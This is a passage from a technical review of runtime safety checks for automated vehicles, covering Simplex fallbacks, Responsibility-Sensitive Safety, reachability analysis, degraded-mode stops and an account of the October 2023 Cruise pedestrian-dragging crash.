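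The Simplex check had no information about checkpoints or restricted areas, so it unsurprisingly failed to detect these faults. The result shows how much the added conditions help when the software has an accurate description of them. If a lane had just been closed, the car would first have to recognise the closure.

The new check completed 52% of trips when it predicted one step ahead and 72% when it predicted four. Its use of the fallback fell from about 17 times per run to about 5. But the four-step version rejected 8% of acceptable commands in fault-free drives, compared with 1% for the one-step version.

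Most of the remaining failures were due to a weak fallback. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had activated but was not enough. It could only slow the car and keep it in its lane, and 21 of the failures happened in dense traffic. Better detection would not have prevented those failures without a more capable fallback.

### Proofs of recovery within a time limit

A backup controller should restore a comfortable safety margin soon after it takes over. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) describes software that tries to prove that a controller does this for every permitted combination of speeds and positions.

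They divide situations into four levels of risk. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 10 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 6.25 metres to stop. With margins of three, two and one seconds of travel, the levels are:

| Distance to the crossing | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| At least 36.25 m | Safer | The primary controller drives |
| 26.25 to 36.25 m | Safe | The backup takes over |
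| 16.25 to 26.25 m | Unsafe | The backup continues to recover |
| Less than 16.25 m | Bad | Emergency braking or another last defence |

The proof has two parts. First, the checks must be frequent enough that the car cannot enter the "bad" level unnoticed between them. Second, once the car drops to "safe", the backup must return it to "safer" within the time limit without letting it enter "bad". The primary controller resumes only at "safer", which also reduces rapid switching.

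The software searches for a counterexample. If a complete search finds none, the property holds throughout the modelled scenario. All the experiments used checks 0.1 seconds apart. For the pedestrian crossing, none of the three versions with a 0.4-second limit passed, but three of the seven with a 0.5-second limit did.

The definition of risk affected the results. The distance margins shrink with speed, so the risk levels barely differ when the car is almost stopped. Nigam and Talcott therefore added a rule that a very slow or very distant car also counts as "safer".

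Following another vehicle was harder to prove safe. When the researchers assumed the leader would brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared, the software completed both parts of the proof, with recovery in 0.2 seconds. At 5 metres per second squared, the ordinary backup failed with limits of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds. A very aggressive backup recovered in 0.2 seconds, but the software could not prove within an hour that the checks were frequent enough. The software also ran out of time on that part of the proof when the leader made an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared. The complete proof therefore covers only gentle braking by the leader, although a sudden stop is more dangerous.

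### What the guarantee assumes

Every method in this section guarantees safety only for the vehicle described in its model. In the dry-road example, the check relies on a stopping distance of 41.3 metres. Small departures from its assumptions can make that figure wrong:

| Assumption | Example of a breach | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate state estimates | The software overestimates the gap by 3 m | The check approves a gap of 39 m |
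| Correct dynamics | Rain halves the available braking | The car needs 74.7 m |
| Timely response | The delay is 522 ms instead of 400 ms | The car needs 43.8 m |
| Working actuators | The brakes deliver 80% of their normal force | The car needs 49.7 m |
| An uncompromised checker | An intruder doubles the stored braking value | The check approves a gap of 25 m |

Engineers can allow for errors with a known maximum size. If the measured gap may be up to 3 metres too long, the check can subtract 3 metres from it. Hobbs and colleagues describe versions of the method that require the vehicle to stay safe for every error within a stated range. But a margin doesn't help if perception misses a pedestrian altogether, because the check then has no obstacle to test. Monitors for bad inputs can catch some of these cases.

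An attacker could also bypass the filter if a compromised unit can send brake or steering messages directly over the CAN bus. The filter therefore has to be the last step before the actuators and run on a computer that the vehicle's connected systems cannot alter.

### The danger of too much caution

Larger margins protect against these errors but also cause more unnecessary stops. Suppose two cars are travelling 20 metres apart at 20 metres per second, and the first brakes at 6 metres per second squared for an obstacle that does not exist. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first with a speed difference of 9 metres per second (20 mph).

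If the first car had braked at 3 metres per second squared instead, the same driver could have avoided the crash with about 13 metres to spare. This is a strong argument for filters that brake early and gently when there is enough distance. A real obstacle that appears at 42 metres requires full braking.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the abrupt switch with a gradual blend. Lui Sha, one of the originators of Simplex, is a co-author. Their method mixes the two controllers' commands:

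u = (1 − λ)u₀ + λu₁

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. If the primary controller would hold a constant speed and the backup would brake at 6 metres per second squared, then at a weight of 0.5 the vehicle brakes at 3. Cao and colleagues developed the method mainly to help controllers learn safely, and tested it in simulation and on a physical cart that balances a pole.

A blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average command sends the vehicle straight into it. A vehicle that blends commands therefore has to check the result before sending it to the actuators.

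## Predicting traffic and keeping a safe escape available

A car stopping before a fixed obstacle needs to account only for its own speed, brakes and delays. In traffic, whether a command is safe also depends on what other road users do over the next few seconds.

A car on a motorway can have other vehicles in front, behind and on both sides, and it could avoid this only by staying parked. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded in this way can do nothing to guarantee that none of the others will hit it.

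On a city street, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) needs about 24 metres to stop, assuming a half-second response and firm braking. A person standing a metre from its lane could step out in less than a second. A car that had to be able to stop whenever someone did this could not pass anyone on the pavement at that speed.

A usable safety check has to exclude some physically possible events. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) limits the behaviour a vehicle must allow for and derives safe distances from those limits. Reachability analysis calculates every position that other road users could occupy under stated limits, then checks the vehicle's plan against all of them.

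### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors developed RSS at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They based it on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The model turns five rules into mathematics:

- Do not hit the vehicle in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way when others fail to give it.
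- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

The first rule requires a safe following distance. RSS assumes that the leader may suddenly brake as hard as the model allows. The follower may still be accelerating during its response time, and then brakes at a rate it can guarantee. The minimum distance is:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

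Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ is the follower's response time, and a is its highest acceleration during that time. The follower's guaranteed braking is b, and the leader's maximum braking is B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s²:

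- During its response time, the follower travels 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 55.1 metres to brake to a stop.
- The leader stops in 25 metres.

The follower therefore needs a gap of 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. If it had to assume that the leader could stop instantly, it could not subtract the 25 metres and would need about 65.4. With identical cars 5 metres long, the larger gap would reduce the lane's capacity from about 1,590 cars an hour to about 1,020.

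When the gap becomes too short, the follower must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If the gap is still too short once it has stopped, it must not start moving again.

The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes starts from the fact that a crash can happen only after the gap has become too short. When the gap first becomes too short, the formula leaves just enough room for a proper response, so the follower either restores the gap or stops without a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for travel along a lane.

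RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, so a car can drive alongside another in the next lane. When two vehicles are heading towards each other, both must brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder.

A car can calculate its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up to get away from someone behind it. If they did, the car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

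Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS is more a way to break safety down into conditions engineers can check than a method of driving. Any planner can choose the route and speed, and an override like those in the previous section can enforce safe distances.

### Reachable sets of other road users

A vehicle's reachable set contains every state it could reach from its current one within stated limits. For example, suppose another car is travelling at 20 m/s, can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² and will not reverse. The table shows how far it could be from its current position, with and without an assumed top speed.

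| Time from now | No top speed | Top speed of 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 16 to 24 m | 16 to 23 m |
| 2 s | 24 to 56 m | 24 to 48 m |
| 3 s | 25 to 96 m | 25 to 73 m |

The range of positions each car could reach grows quickly, and after a few seconds the ranges of several cars can cover the whole road. Assuming that drivers follow traffic rules helps keep these ranges smaller. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, assume that other vehicles stay within set limits on acceleration and speed, and do not reverse or move into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that driver alone.

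The software also calculates the area that its own car could occupy, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect steering. It accepts a plan only if this area never overlaps with the area that others could occupy at the same moment:

O_car(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for every time t in the plan

### One planning cycle

A planner usually expects others to do the most likely thing, such as keep a constant speed. If the car could move only when its whole intended route was safe against every other possibility, it would often be stuck. Pek and colleagues therefore verify only the first part of the route, followed by an emergency trajectory:

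1. The software predicts the areas that other road users could occupy.
2. It takes the first part of the planner's route and adds an emergency trajectory, which might brake or swerve to safety. It looks for the latest point at which the emergency trajectory could begin.
3. It checks the combined path for any overlap with the predicted areas.
4. If there is none, the car stores the emergency trajectory and drives the first part of the route. Meanwhile, the software starts the next cycle.

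If the software doesn't verify a new plan in time, the car follows the stored emergency trajectory. The earlier check covered everything other road users could do within the stated limits, so the trajectory is still safe. If the software later verifies a new plan, the car can return to normal driving.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a junction 50 metres away, where another car is waiting in a side street. The software assumes that the waiting car could pull out at any moment. The approaching car needs a new plan every half-second. In each plan, it drives on for 7.5 metres and then brakes to a stop at 7 m/s², which takes another 16.1 metres, so it needs 23.6 metres of free road.

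| Time | Distance to the junction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | New plan verified |
| 0.5 s | 42.5 m | New plan verified |
| 1 s | 35 m | New plan verified |
| 1.5 s | 27.5 m | New plan verified |
| 2 s | 20 m | No new plan, so the stored stop begins |

The car stops 3.9 metres before the junction. If the other car had driven away in the meantime, the software could have verified a new plan and the automated car would have continued without braking.

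The car would also follow the stored trajectory if the computer running the safety software failed. Pek and colleagues propose keeping the trajectory in a separate backup memory, which they say would remove the need for a second computer to run the safety software. The car would still need working power, steering and brakes, and the trajectory would have to end somewhere the car can safely stay.

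### Online verification up to 2020

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) had already tested such checks in drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and colleagues later added the emergency trajectories and tested them in two simulated scenarios.

In the first case, another car on a motorway could suddenly move into the automated car's lane, and the software found an escape onto the hard shoulder. In the second case, a pedestrian about 20 metres ahead crossed against a red light while the car was travelling at 13.8 metres per second (31 mph). The car followed its emergency trajectory and avoided a collision. Each cycle took 14 to 16 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, fast enough for a planner that runs ten times a second.

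Pek, Althoff and two colleagues published a larger evaluation in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020, using simulations based on data from real drives in Munich. The software predicted traffic three to six seconds ahead, according to *The accident preventers* (2020), an article from the researchers' employer, the Technical University of Munich. To save time, it used simplified models that could move more freely than real cars and pedestrians. The predicted areas were therefore larger than necessary, but they still included every movement a real road user could make within the rules.

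Althoff reported that the software prevented accidents and brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies without making its normal driving worse. The result mattered because earlier researchers had considered such detailed predictions too slow to be practical. But it came from simulations by the method's developers, who assumed that other road users obeyed traffic law.

### Experiments with a small racing car

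Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tested a simpler method on the F1/10, a racing car one-tenth of normal size. A Simplex system checked one of three primary controllers:

- a path follower, which kept to the centre of the track and did not avoid obstacles
- a gap follower, which steered towards the widest open space
- a neural network, which steered from camera images and had learned by imitating a path follower

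The check ran 20 times a second and predicted where the car could go in the next second if it held its current command. Each run had 25 milliseconds to finish. It started with a rough overestimate of this reachable set and refined it while time remained. If the set touched a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted path, a cautious version of the gap follower took over. The primary controller had to produce safe commands for 1.5 seconds before it could resume control.

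In simulation, the researchers tried each controller at three speeds, with and without obstacles, and with two different numbers of opponents. They did five one-minute runs of each combination, which gave 60 runs per controller with the override and 60 without it.

| Primary controller | Runs with a collision, no override | Runs with a collision, override |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
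| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The override cut total collisions from 81 to 22, but it increased the gap follower's collisions to ten, all at the lowest speed and with the smaller number of opponents. Musau and colleagues write that collisions fell for this controller too, but their own figures show an increase.

The researchers had not verified the backup controller, so the vehicle could still crash after a correct warning. The check also assumed that opponents would keep their speed and direction, apart from small measurement errors. Pek and colleagues' method allows for braking, acceleration and lane changes, so its predictions are safer but cover more of the road.

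Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions in later runs by predicting further ahead, but the cautious backup then drove much more of the time. Uncertainty also made the backup drive more. The neural network drove 80% of the time when the car's dynamics and position were known exactly. Its share fell to 45% when the values describing the dynamics could be wrong by 30%, and to below 2% when they could be wrong by 45% and the position was estimated from sensors.

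The method also ran on the physical car's small onboard computer, where it missed fewer than 2% of its deadlines on average. This shows real-time checks do not need powerful hardware, but the car's top speed in these experiments was only 1.5 metres per second (3 mph). A full-size car travelling at 15 metres per second takes more than two seconds to stop, so it would have to predict further ahead, where uncertainty affects predictions most.

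### Checking newer planners

Recent methods check safety while choosing a plan. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model proposes driving actions, and the software goes through them until reachability analysis verifies one as safe. In parallel, it calculates emergency trajectories, each ending in a state that stays safe indefinitely. The car therefore does not have to follow a poor suggestion from the language model.

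*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) applies the idea to planners that generate many candidate paths and choose among them. It uses fast calculations on ranges of values to compute the full reachable set of every candidate, not just the final choice.

RSS can also show how much a network delay increases the safe distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to driving functions that run outside the vehicle. If a remote computer added the 380-millisecond round trip that Motional reported, the response time in the following example would rise from 0.5 to 0.88 seconds, and the safe distance would grow from 40.4 to 52.6 metres.

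### Hidden pedestrians

Neither method protects a pedestrian the car cannot see unless the software assumes someone might be there. Pek and colleagues' software predicts movements only for road users the car has detected. RSS has a rule for limited visibility, but engineers still have to decide how fast a hidden person might move.

Suppose a pedestrian could appear from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead. With a half-second response and braking at 7 m/s², the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at 8.8 m/s (20 mph) or less. At 5 metres from the van, the limit falls to 5.6 m/s (12 mph), and it keeps falling as the car gets closer. If the pedestrian could run out at any speed, the car would have to creep past every van. Assuming a top speed for pedestrians lets the car continue once it can pass the van before anyone could reach its path.

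*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a blocked view as a separate mode. The car's dynamics stay the same, but its safe set of positions and speeds is smaller until it can see that the area is clear. The review also covers planners that prepare a branch for each possible outcome.

### Drivers who break the rules

In the junction example, the car stopped because the software did not assume that the waiting driver would give way. It would stop whenever someone was waiting, which would annoy passengers and block traffic. *Limiting Computation Levels in Prioritized Trajectory Planning with Safety Guarantees* (2024) reports similar caution in a simulation of three connected vehicles. Reachability analysis prevented a collision that happened without it, but one vehicle stopped before the junction because another might have entered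 its path.

If the software assumes instead that the waiting driver will give way, the car can keep moving. But the software can drop that assumption only after the driver has broken the rule. If the other car pulls out when the automated car is 12 metres away, the automated car no longer has room for a 16-metre stop. The pedestrian in Pek and colleagues' test was about 20 metres away, which left enough room to stop.

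The physical limits can also be too narrow. That test assumed that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². Someone who suddenly starts to run can easily exceed this, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

### Wrong perception

A car cannot keep a safe distance from a vehicle it has not detected. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes this criticism of RSS, and the criticism applies equally to reachability analysis. Forging or hiding an object in the sensor data would have the same effect.

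Reachability analysis can handle errors of a known maximum size by starting from a range of positions and speeds. If another car's position may be wrong by up to 1 metre and its speed by up to 1 metre per second, the far end of its predicted range three seconds later is 4 metres farther out than it would be without those errors.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use separate sensing systems to prevent such misses. They aim for less than one death per billion hours of driving, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would suffice to validate the sensing. Their argument holds only if the systems fail independently, since even a few shared causes of error would make joint failures far more common.

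### Slippery roads

If rain halves both vehicles' braking in the following example, the safe distance rises from 40.4 to 70.5 metres. A car still using the dry-road values would be 30 metres too close. RSS allows different values for wet or icy roads, but according to *VLM-CASE* (2026), many methods for adjusting such values have no source of information about the surroundings.

An emergency trajectory has the same weakness. In the junction example, the stored stop begins 20 metres from the junction and takes 16.1 metres on a dry road. With half the braking, it would take 32.1 metres, and the car would stop 12 metres past the edge of the junction. The software has to assume the lower friction before it accepts the plan, because once the wheels slip, there may be no other escape.

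Zheng and colleagues found that, in the research they reviewed, methods for physical hazards usually come with formal guarantees, whereas methods for unfamiliar or misunderstood scenes rely heavily on tests. A loss of friction is much easier to model mathematically than an object the car has never encountered.

### Whether "safe" only means "not to blame"

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, but Mobileye's paper states that it cannot keep the car out of every crash. Critics can object that this makes safety a matter of blame, because a car may satisfy every formula and still hit someone whose behaviour fell outside the model.

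Suppose the leader in the following example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. A follower 40.4 metres behind could follow the distance rule exactly and still hit it at about 6 metres per second (14 mph). Under the formula, the leader would be at fault, but the people in both cars could still be hurt.

The fifth rule partly answers the objection, because it requires the car to avoid a crash whoever is at fault. In this example, the follower brakes at only 4 m/s², the rate it can guarantee. If it could brake at 7 m/s² on that road, the rule would require it to do so, and it would stop with almost 19 metres to spare.

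Every driver has to assume something about how others will behave. IEEE's *Working Group Materials*, from the engineering association's group on automated driving, argue that automated vehicles must do the same, and that formal models make these assumptions open to inspection. A learned planner also relies on such assumptions, but they are hidden in its training.

This reply shows that some assumption is necessary, but it does not justify any particular one. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the values. That would be better than leaving them to manufacturers, which benefit from shorter gaps and faster trips. Regulators should still count every crash, as Waymo's comparison with human drivers does, because counting only crashes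 caused by the automated car would hide the effect of a bad assumption.

The standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022) sets out a minimum list of assumptions about what other road users may reasonably do. It does not cover errors in perception and prediction, or guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment in May added scenarios and types of road user, and that a guide from April 2025 helps developers apply the standard.

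### Commercial use

Mobileye's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* (2026) names RSS as one of two safety frameworks behind Mobileye Drive, the company's commercial self-driving system. In the other, Primary-Guardian-Fallback, an independent "Guardian" layer checks every driving decision. The article doesn't give the values used in the RSS formulas or the number of times the Guardian has intervened, so outsiders cannot judge from it how cautious the system is.

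Mobility Engineering Technology's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year* reported that Volkswagen's self-driving ID. Buzz van uses Mobileye's RSS-based driving policy. It also reported plans for Uber to use the vans in Los Angeles and Lyft to use Mobileye-equipped vehicles in Dallas in 2026. Volkswagen began pre-series production in Hanover in March 2026 and planned to build up to about 500 vans that year, according to MOIA's *Europe’s first industrially produced roboshuttle with Mobileye technology enters pre-series production* (2026).

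Mobileye (2026) reports that vehicles with Mobileye Drive held more than 60% of Germany's valid level 4 testing permits in September. This share reflects how widely companies are testing the system but does not measure how safely it drives. Mobileye (2026) also reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended its safety management system in March after a year-long review. The review covered the company's processes and responsibilities, so it is not evidence that the RSS formulas prevent crashes.

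There is less public evidence that reachability analysis is used commercially. BMW helped fund the Munich research and supplied the recorded city scenario for Pek and colleagues' test, but neither fact shows that its production cars use the method.

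## Degraded driving, safe stops and restarts

When a fault or an unfamiliar situation makes normal driving unsafe, a driverless car has five main options. It can continue at a lower speed or with fewer functions, pull over, stop in its lane, ask remote staff for help, or restart a failed computer. It can also combine these, for example by pulling over and then restarting the computer.

### Matching the response to what still works

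A car can reasonably continue if it can stop within the range of its remaining sensors. Suppose dirt on a lidar cuts its reliable range to 20 metres. With a half-second response and braking at 7 m/s², the car can travel at up to 13.6 m/s (30 mph). If a brake fault also halves its braking, the limit falls to 10.2 m/s (23 mph). The software has to account for both faults together, because a speed that is safe with either one may be too high with both.

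Cars can also lose functions gradually. Bagchi and colleagues describe perception systems, such as LiteReconfig and Agile3D, that adjust their processing when computing power is short. Some planners in the review by Zheng and colleagues treat blind spots left by failed sensors as if they contained obstacles. Another method widens the safety margin as the estimated uncertainty in the software's measurements grows. This avoids an abrupt switch, but the margin will be too small if that uncertainty is underestimated.

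The table gives one reasonable set of responses.

| Sensing | Steering | Braking | Power | Remote link | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Full | Full | Lost | Continue, but stop somewhere suitable if the car needs help |
| One of several overlapping sensors lost | Full | Full | Full | Any | Slow down, finish the trip and return to the depot |
| Full | Full | Backup only | Full | Any | Brake early and pull over soon |
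| Full | Full | Full | One of two supplies lost | Any | Pull over soon |
| Short range only | Full | Full | Full | Any | Crawl to the nearest suitable place |
| Nothing ahead | Full | Full | Full | Any | Brake in the lane, following the last verified path |
| Full | Lost | Full | Full | Any | Brake in the lane |
| Uncertain after a collision | Full | Full | Full | Any | Stay still until people have checked around and under the car |

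The remote link makes little difference to these responses because it may be unavailable, and even when it works, the car has to be safe while it waits for an answer.

Stopping in the lane is a poor choice on a fast road if the car can still steer and detect obstacles. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², needs about 109 metres to stop. If the car has stopped just past a bend or the crest of a hill, the driver may not see it until they are closer than that.

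The robotaxi company Cruise (2024) used a similar scale with five degraded states:

1. The car has a minor fault and finishes its shift.
2. It finishes the trip under tighter limits and returns to base for repair.
3. It pulls over at the side of the road.
4. A secondary system slows the car to a stop while steering it away from high-risk places such as junctions.
5. The main driving system has failed completely, and the car stops quickly in its lane.

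### Minimal risk conditions and UN Regulation 157

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that takes a vehicle to a minimal risk condition, the stable state in which a trip can end. Zheng and colleagues express the requirements mathematically. If S is the set of states within the safety limits, M is the set of minimal risk conditions and K is the arrival time, then:

x(t) ∈ S for every t from 0 to K

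x(t) ∈ M for every t from K onwards

The first line excludes a manoeuvre that hits a cyclist on the way to the kerb. The second excludes a stop that the vehicle cannot hold, such as one on a slope without a working parking brake.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed requirements for cars that keep themselves in lane while a driver remains available. It covers roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The original version took effect in January 2021, and the 2023 version allows speeds of up to 130 km/h (81 mph). When the system can no longer continue, the sequence is:

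1. The system asks the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime.
2. It strengthens the warning within 4 seconds.
3. If the driver does not respond, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure it may start at once.
4. It switches on the hazard lights and normally aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².
5. It stops in the place that reduces risk most in the circumstances, such as the hard shoulder or, failing that, its own lane.
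6. The system then switches off, and the car must not move again without manual input.

For a planned event, such as the car's motorway exit, the system has to make the request early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does not respond. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the 10 seconds before it starts braking and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². The system therefore has to make the request at least 524 metres before the exit.

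A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. It should aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s². Even if the sensors detect nothing behind, the system must assume that a vehicle is approaching from the edge of their range.

A robotaxi cannot follow the whole sequence because it has no driver to take over or to give the manual input needed to move again. The UN rules of 2026 cover vehicles without drivers, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that experts amended the rules' fallback requirements before adoption. A GlobalAutoRegs entry from May 2026 lists a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one annex table.

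The newer wording is more accurate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that SAE's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that reduces it as far as possible. A stop in a motorway lane can meet that definition while leaving the passengers in serious danger.

### Enough redundancy to finish the manoeuvre

Without a driver as the last backup, a car has to finish the manoeuvre with whatever still works after the first fault. It therefore needs a second means of steering, braking, computing and detecting obstacles, with separate power supplies for the main and backup systems. No single fault should be able to disable both systems.

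A car should usually pull over soon after an essential part fails, even if a backup keeps it driving normally. Suppose the remaining steering circuit fails once in 10,000 hours on average. The chance that it fails while the car takes one minute to pull over is about 1 in 600,000, but over a 30-minute trip it is 1 in 20,000. The risk may be higher if the faults are related. For example, water that has shorted one circuit may reach the other within minutes.

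The backup can be simpler than the main system. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only the wheel speeds and the steering angle. It works best over short distances, because an error in the car's heading takes it further off course the further it travels. If the heading is wrong by one degree and the car brakes at 4 m/s² from 54 km/h, it stops after 28 metres, about half a metre off course. With the same braking from 130 km/h, it would end up 2.8 metres off course, which could put it in the next lane.

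Duplicate parts add weight and cost. The car also needs a way to choose between them, and that mechanism can fail too. Zheng and colleagues note that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect such failures.

### Reacting or keeping several responses open

Zheng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contingency planning. A reactive planner follows its normal plan until the software detects a fault or another driver's manoeuvre, then switches to a prepared response. A branching planner computes responses to several possible futures at once. All the branches begin with the same commands because the software cannot yet determine which future will happen, and they separate when new information can distinguish between those futures.

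The review illustrates this with a car that might cut in on a motorway. An automated car is travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph). Another car, 40 metres ahead in the next lane, is travelling steadily at 15 metres per second and may move across. The software will detect within two seconds whether that car is changing lanes.

A reactive planner keeps the car's speed constant for those two seconds. A branching planner brakes gently at 2 m/s², which prepares for a cut-in but still allows the car to continue if there is none. With either planner, the automated car then takes another half-second to respond to a cut-in and must stay at least 5 metres behind the other car.

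| | Reactive plan | Branching plan |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after two seconds | 25 m/s | 21 m/s |
| Gap after two seconds | 20 m | 24 m |
| Braking needed if the other car cuts in | 5 m/s² | 1.1 m/s² |
| Time lost if it does not | None | About half a second |

On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the reactive planner would hit the other car at about 3 metres per second (7 mph). Its response would be correct but would start too late. The branching planner would avoid the collision without using all the available braking.

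Even if the software estimates only a 10% chance of a cut-in, the planner still needs a branch that keeps a safe response available. Zheng and colleagues suggest, as an example, treating the question of whether a vehicle will cut in as settled only once the software is more than 95% sure of one outcome. That works only if the software's estimates are reliable.

Branching takes more computing. If each of five nearby cars may or may not cut in, there are 32 combinations, and with ten cars there are 1,024. Planners therefore have to drop some branches, and one of those might be what actually happens. Recent methods can run in tens of milliseconds if the number of branches is limited.

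Zheng and colleagues find that most methods for handling faults inside the vehicle are reactive. This makes sense for a sudden failure, when the first priority is to stabilise or stop the car. But many reactive methods assume that the software recognises a fault at once, whereas a sensor can drift out of alignment over weeks. Borderline measurements could then cause the rapid switching that latched systems avoid.

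The two approaches work well together. A branching planner can require every branch to end in a state from which a reactive fallback can keep the car safe. In one system in the review that uses this idea, a quick test flags an unfamiliar scene, and the planner keeps a fallback route available while a slower large language model works out a response. Cars waiting for an answer from remote staff need similar protection.

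### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. She had been crossing against a red signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. Cruise later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The table combines Exponent's timings with the time Koopman gives for when remote staff connected.

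| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
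| 5.8 | The software detects abnormal wheel rotation and enters a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The software detected the collision but wrongly placed the pedestrian beside the car instead of in front of it. Just before impact, she was so close that the lidars used by the collision detection system picked up only her raised leg. After a frontal collision, the software would have made an emergency stop and kept the car there, but after a side collision it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic.

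The car was already in the outermost lane, but the stored map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software calculated that the car still had to move over. If either the collision location or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not recognise or track them. The car stopped only because her body had made one rear wheel turn differently from the others. Koopman cites an estimate from the investigation that the car could otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

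Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman classes the problem as a functional insufficiency, the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. He argues that after a collision a car should locate every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it, before it moves, and should wait briefly for remote staff. The Cruise car waited 0.05 seconds. Waiting a few more seconds would have let staff connect before it moved, but would have blocked a lane for slightly longer.

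Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly. Regulation 157 does not cover city streets, and it might not have prevented the movement even if it did. It forbids a car to move off after a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the Cruise car first stopped before its manoeuvre had begun.

The investigation and Koopman disagree on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. But its calculation shows that a braking command up to 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision, and the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that. Koopman's view that the car had time to stop fits these timings better. To stop in time, though, the software would have had to react to the danger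 in the next lane or brake the instant she landed.

Cruise handled the aftermath badly too. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had contacted them. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had been told that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found that staff tried to show regulators the full video, but connection problems interfered and nobody pointed out the dragging. It found no evidence that staff deliberately tried to mislead regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that Quinn Emanuel's investigation presents Cruise as favourably as possible, since Cruise commissioned it while trying to regain regulators' trust.

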